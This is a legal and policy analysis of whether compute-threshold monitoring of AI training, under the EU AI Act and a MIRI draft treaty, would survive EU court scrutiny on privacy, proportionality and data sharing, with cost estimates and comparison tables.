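Threshold monitoring is more likely to pass than blanket logging because it doesn't cover most people, but how much more likely depends on the threshold. The AI Act's notification requirement covers tens of models, mostly from large companies. The MIRI draft would require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and bar clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Those limits are low enough to affect universities and small firms.

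### What the limits mean in days and money

Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them running at half speed perform 16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5, or about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, they reach 10²² FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁴, where the draft's ban begins, in about four years. The earlier figures of 18 days and five years assumed 40 per cent of full speed.

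Less precise arithmetic shortens these times, because an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The last row assumes a chip that doubles its speed again with 4-bit numbers.

| Arithmetic | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 15 days | 4 years |
| 8-bit | 7 days | 2 years |
| 4-bit | Under 4 days | 1 year |

The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer cannot use lower precision to stay under the threshold. A European law would need a similar counting rule. Without one, two engineers could disagree about whether a run had crossed the threshold, and the law might not be clear enough.

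Runs at the two training limits also cost far less than a run at the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At $5.60 per chip-hour, the price Sastry and colleagues used in 2024, a 16-bit run of 10²² FLOP costs about $31,000, one of 10²⁴ costs $3.1 million, and one of 10²⁵ costs $31 million. Heim and colleagues designed their cloud scheme for customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a modest research grant could pay for a run that needed approval under the MIRI draft.

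The hardware limit is also expressed in memory, as 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. An animation studio with 54 graphics cards of 24 gigabytes each in one building would exceed it, even if it never trained a model, because the draft may count hardware that its owner could repurpose for AI.

### How many European organisations the limits would affect

No published count of European organisations with more than 16 H100-equivalents appears to exist, but two sources allow a rough estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 50,000 H100-equivalents in the EU in March 2025, in a dataset covering 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. If the dataset covered the same share of EU capacity, the EU had 250,000 to 500,000 in total.

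The total has probably grown since. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI figure of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. The EU had about 5 per cent of the combined American, Chinese and European capacity in the 2025 dataset. If it still has that share, it has about a million chips.

Most of these chips are in a few large data centres. If a tenth were in small clusters averaging 50 chips, about 2,000 organisations would own or host such a cluster. If customers rented those small clusters for a month at a time, up to 24,000 could use one in a year. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed share and could easily be several times too high or too low. Even 24,000 customers would be about five per 100,000 people in the EU, whereas the 2006 Data Retention Directive covered practically everyone.

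The numbers are much smaller for the AI Act's threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months.

The 16-chip limit exempts a gamer's home computer, but it applies to clusters rather than users, so it may not exempt a student who rents one chip from a cloud firm. Her chip is in a building with thousands of others, and a system that checks how those chips are used could record her work too. The draft would put more people in her position by moving many small clusters into large facilities, where their owners would use them remotely.

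A government could largely avoid this problem if the monitoring system did not identify customers whose jobs stayed below the training threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that would check what chips were doing without revealing code or data to the inspectors. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these devices. The paper also covers only thousands of chips running for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Running at half speed for two months, 2,000 H100s perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 500 times the draft's threshold for approval.

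### Is size an objective link to the danger?

The Irish judgment of 2022 lets countries devise new targeting criteria if they are objective and non-discriminatory. A size threshold meets this condition fairly easily, because it doesn't depend on the owner's religion or address. It also targets an activity rather than a population, so a company can avoid coverage by training a smaller model. A resident of one of Belgium's retention zones would have to move house, and might find nowhere uncovered to move to.

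*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identifies practical strengths of compute thresholds that also matter legally. Developers can estimate compute before they build a model, so they can foresee whether the law will apply. Data centre operators may also be able to check the figure, which would give a court firmer evidence than an official's suspicion.

Most large users are innocent, but a challenger probably could not win on that point alone. The CJEU allows data retention targeted at strategic places such as airports, even though this covers thousands of innocent travellers, and a large data centre is a similarly strategic place.

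The more serious objection is that the size of a training run is an imperfect sign of what a model can do. The California report advises against using training compute alone, because different kinds of model need vastly different amounts and compute does not show how widely people will use a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call training run size "sometimes a proxy" for risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can build on existing models to obtain advanced abilities while staying below the AI Act's threshold.

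These errors have different legal consequences. A threshold that misses some dangerous models is less useful, but the courts have not required a measure to catch everyone. If the threshold covers many harmless models, the state has to explain why a higher one would not be enough.

That explanation would be hard to give at 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues write that models trained at this scale "have so far appeared to be innocuous". They would monitor such runs partly to catch algorithmic improvements before they became dangerous. A court might accept early warning as an aim, but the CJEU approved targeting areas where the rate of serious crime is already high, not areas where it might rise.

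Other proposals for restricting AI would also help a challenger. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI draft with three others that set numerical limits:

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
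| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

(The last two cluster figures are converted from limits of 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.) If people who share MIRI's general concern would supervise training only above a threshold 1,000 times higher, the state would have to show why their limits were too lax. MIRI answers that nobody knows where the danger begins. That is a reasonable argument for a safety margin, but it does not show how wide the margin should be.

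Strict necessity also matters less when a threshold covers only companies, so a duty to send a short notice about a run of 10²² FLOP might well be upheld. But the MIRI draft requires far more than a notice, and because such a run costs $31,000, some of the developers would be individuals.

### The AI Act notice and cloud customer checks

The AI Act's notice would almost certainly pass. It resembles the EU's tax reporting rules, which the CJEU upheld in 2024, in that a listed feature triggers a limited report about lawful conduct. The notice also does not identify the model's users.

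The Act also presumes from a model's size that it poses systemic risk, but a developer may argue that its model is an exception, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. For example, the developer of a very large model that only predicts the weather could say so in the notice. The Commission may reject the argument, but the procedure reduces the harm an imperfect criterion can do.

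The Commission's AI Office can follow up by questioning particular developers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. A request to a named company about its own product is much easier to justify than a standing order to store records on every customer.

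Customer checks by cloud firms would fill the main gap in the Act, which is that it relies on developers' own figures. Each kind of data they collect needs a separate assessment. Cloud firms could register every customer's name and address, since both European courts have allowed this for phone users. They should start keeping detailed records of a customer's use only once that use passes a high threshold. To know who has passed it, a firm must count every customer's chip-hours, but it already does this for billing.

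IP addresses, which the 2024 US draft rules included, would cause more difficulty. An EU law requiring compute providers to keep them for all customers would probably have to meet the CJEU's conditions for internet providers, including watertight separation from other retained data if the aim were to fight ordinary crime.

Heim and colleagues cite laws that make phone companies retain customer data, including Australia's, as precedents for giving cloud firms a regulatory role. In Europe, these precedents would weaken their case if the cloud scheme covered every customer. Their focus on the largest customers is a better defence of the scheme than these precedents.

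### Falling thresholds, stronger chips and split runs

A selective threshold may not stay selective, because a government would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. The earlier example assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates of this factor from 3 to 60.

| Fall in the threshold | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
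|---|---|---|
| From 16 H100-equivalents to one | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| From 10²⁵ to 10²² FLOP | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |

The highest estimate may not describe a lasting trend. Barnett, who works at MIRI, accepts that lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters would make tracking more intrusive. He thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

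The AI Act faces pressure in the opposite direction, because more models cross a fixed threshold as large training runs become common. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still lists 10²⁵ in the text as of July 2026. The Commission must amend the figure when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", but by April, according to Bertuzzi, it had not committed to doing so.

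*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines thresholds that move with the largest existing model. If that model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, for instance, a rule could cover only new models above 10²⁶. This would keep the number of regulated developers fairly small. However, the rule would miss a dangerous model of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is no safer because a larger one exists. A relative threshold would therefore suit a law about the most advanced models better than a law about a fixed level of danger.

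Stronger consumer chips would also make a fixed limit less selective, though probably more slowly. If a gaming card has a fifth of an H100's speed and cards double in speed every two years, a single card would take almost 13 years to match 16 H100s. The limit would then cover private homes, which the Convention protects more strongly than business premises, and the state could no longer argue that it was mainly regulating companies.

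Developers could also divide a run among smaller clusters. Scher and Thiergart think this may require monitoring even fairly small data centres. Barnett lists several possible responses. One, a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters, would restrict hardware without recording anyone's behaviour. Another, asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, would be much harder to justify legally because it would involve automated analysis of everyone's traffic data, which the CJEU allows only during a serious threat to national security.

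For rented chips, cloud firms could report only customers who used at least a tenth of the threshold, which would be milder than logging everyone. Under the AI Act's threshold, reporting would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $3.1 million of chip time, and would still exclude nearly all customers. If each firm could recognise several accounts belonging to the same customer, a developer who reached the full threshold would need to use more than ten firms to avoid being reported. A determined developer might manage this, but a government would have to explain why that remaining risk justified keeping records on everyone else.

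Existing case law suggests how courts might control reductions in the threshold. In the Irish judgment, the CJEU required authorities to change the areas they target when the reasons for selecting them change. By analogy, a government should have to justify each reduction with evidence about models of the newly covered size, and raise the threshold again if the evidence no longer supported the lower one. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the training thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China approved an extension. A law that let one official immediately bring thousands more organisations under monitoring would have difficulty meeting the foreseeability requirement.

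### Searching for undeclared chips

A threshold limits whom the state monitors, but the search for people who exceed it may cover many more. A government therefore needs a separate justification for the search. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs of a data centre disappear as it shrinks:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building |
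| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container |

According to a single analysis of public information, satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has hidden them, but smaller sites are much harder to detect. Intelligence agencies may do better.

The paper cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. Searching electricity records for customers above that threshold would mostly concern industrial companies. A cluster drawing 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers, some of which, such as supermarkets with freezers, also use power around the clock.

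Suppose a search of two million businesses found all 200 hidden clusters but also flagged 1 per cent of the other businesses. About 20,000 innocent businesses would come under suspicion, and about 99 per cent of alerts would be wrong. The CJEU accepted a high error rate in air passenger screening because an official had to review each match. Reviewing a suspected cluster might require a visit to the premises. Extending the search to homes would be more intrusive, since detailed meter readings can show when people wake up and when they are away.

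An order requiring chip sellers to name everyone who had bought more than 16 H100-equivalents would be easier to defend, because most such buyers are companies and the records show purchases rather than anyone's daily habits. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to looking for secret data centres. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have authorities make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, but it does not require a register of every such sale.

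Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, so a compulsory search could concentrate on the remaining 4.5 million. A government should probably look for the owners of those chips before asking for records on smaller buyers. A search that included gaming cards could cover millions of households and would lose most of its legal advantages.

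Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter's power supply could hide a large data centre. These inspections would be fairly limited, since the criterion is objective and an inspector could quickly see whether the building contained furnaces or servers. But the *Italgomme* requirements would still apply, and an open-ended power to enter any building with high electricity bills would probably fail them.

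The draft's timetable suggests a more cautious approach. The coalition would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. If authorities had to justify each extension of the search, they would try the less intrusive versions first. Scher and colleagues warn that a staged process gives states more time to hide chips, so acting quickly may conflict with the legal requirement of necessity.

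Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal barriers out of their analysis but acknowledge that they may matter before the technical limits do. That seems likely for a 16-chip limit, because the state would need its widest searches to find the clusters that are hardest to detect and, individually, least able to train a dangerous model.

### Sharing data with the United States and China

The MIRI draft would send two very different kinds of information to its technical body. One is a register of covered clusters, which each country would update at least every 90 days. It would list their location, chip types, quantities, available serial numbers and network connections, but little personal data. European companies could object that the register exposed trade secrets, and governments might worry about sabotage, but privacy law would probably not prevent its transfer if it left out individual owners'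 names.

For each training run above 10²² FLOP, however, the report must include all training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The technical body would share information about declared runs with both governments.

Suppose a hospital in Lyon spent $31,000 training a model on its patients' scans. Under the general rule, foreign officials could examine the scans before the training began. The technical body could exempt medical work, but the hospital would depend on that body's decision.

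Under the draft, staff would have supervised access, the system would log each access, and inspectors could not take data away. These safeguards would reduce the risk of theft. But in *Privacy International* the CJEU treated a transfer of data as a form of access, so it would probably be concerned with what foreign officials could see as well as what they could copy.

The Court's opinion on the Canadian passenger agreement suggests several objections:

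- The report must include the code and data but "is not limited to" them, so the list of data is open-ended.
- The training data could include sensitive information, such as health records, which the Court excluded from the Canadian agreement.
- The United States and China can veto the technical body's decisions and jointly dismiss its head, so it could hardly serve as the independent supervisor of their access.
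- Their council may give sensitive information to other governments that it invites to its discussions.

The EU could try to negotiate a narrower exchange, in which a European authority would inspect the code and data and tell the coalition only the size of the run, the general method and whether the developer had followed the rules. The United States and China might not trust its report. Devices of the kind Baker and colleagues describe might eventually satisfy both sides, since they could confirm compliance without showing the data to either government.

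A different international body might be easier to reconcile with European law. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety. If European governments helped write its rules, they could require independent supervision and a closed list of data from the start.

### Design conditions and ratings

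As drafted, the 10²² FLOP rule would probably fail at the EU Court of Justice, mainly because of the access it gives foreign inspectors. The 16-chip limit is harder to judge. A duty to register clusters of that size would have a good chance of passing, but compulsory relocation would also limit the owners' property rights, which both the Charter and the Convention protect. The state would have to show that inspecting the chips where they were would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure monitoring built into the chips is two to five years away, and once it exists the state might no longer be able to show this.

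The table rates the schemes against conditions from the European rulings. The last condition is an inference from the Irish judgment, and the ratings are predictions by analogy. "Depends" means the proposal leaves the point to the eventual law.

| Condition | Ruling | AI Act notice | Cloud customer checks | 16-chip limit | 10²² FLOP approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold relates to the danger and excludes most people | *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) | Met | Met, if detailed records start at a high threshold | Partly met; small cloud users may be covered | Doubtful |
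| The law lists exactly which data the authorities receive | *Opinion 1/15* (2017) | Mostly met | Depends | Mostly met for the register | Not met |
| Storage of personal data lasts no longer than necessary | *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Little personal data involved | Depends | No period in Article V of the draft | No period in Article IV of the draft |
| Inspections need reasons and a prompt, binding review | *Italgomme* (2025) | No routine inspections | Depends | Not met by Article V | Not met by Article IV |
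| An independent authority supervises the use of personal data | *Opinion 1/15* (2017) | Met | Met under existing EU data protection law | Not met | Not met |
| Foreign recipients give equivalent protection | *Opinion 1/15* (2017) | No foreign recipient | Met, if data stay in the EU | Could be met by sending only site totals | Not met |
| A person checks automated alerts before anyone acts on them | *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) | No automated alerts | Depends | Met, if an inspection comes first | Met, because inspectors decide |
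| A lower threshold needs fresh justification | *G.D.* (2022), by analogy | Met; the Commission must adopt a new act | Depends | Not met for the first 30 days | Not met for the first 30 days |
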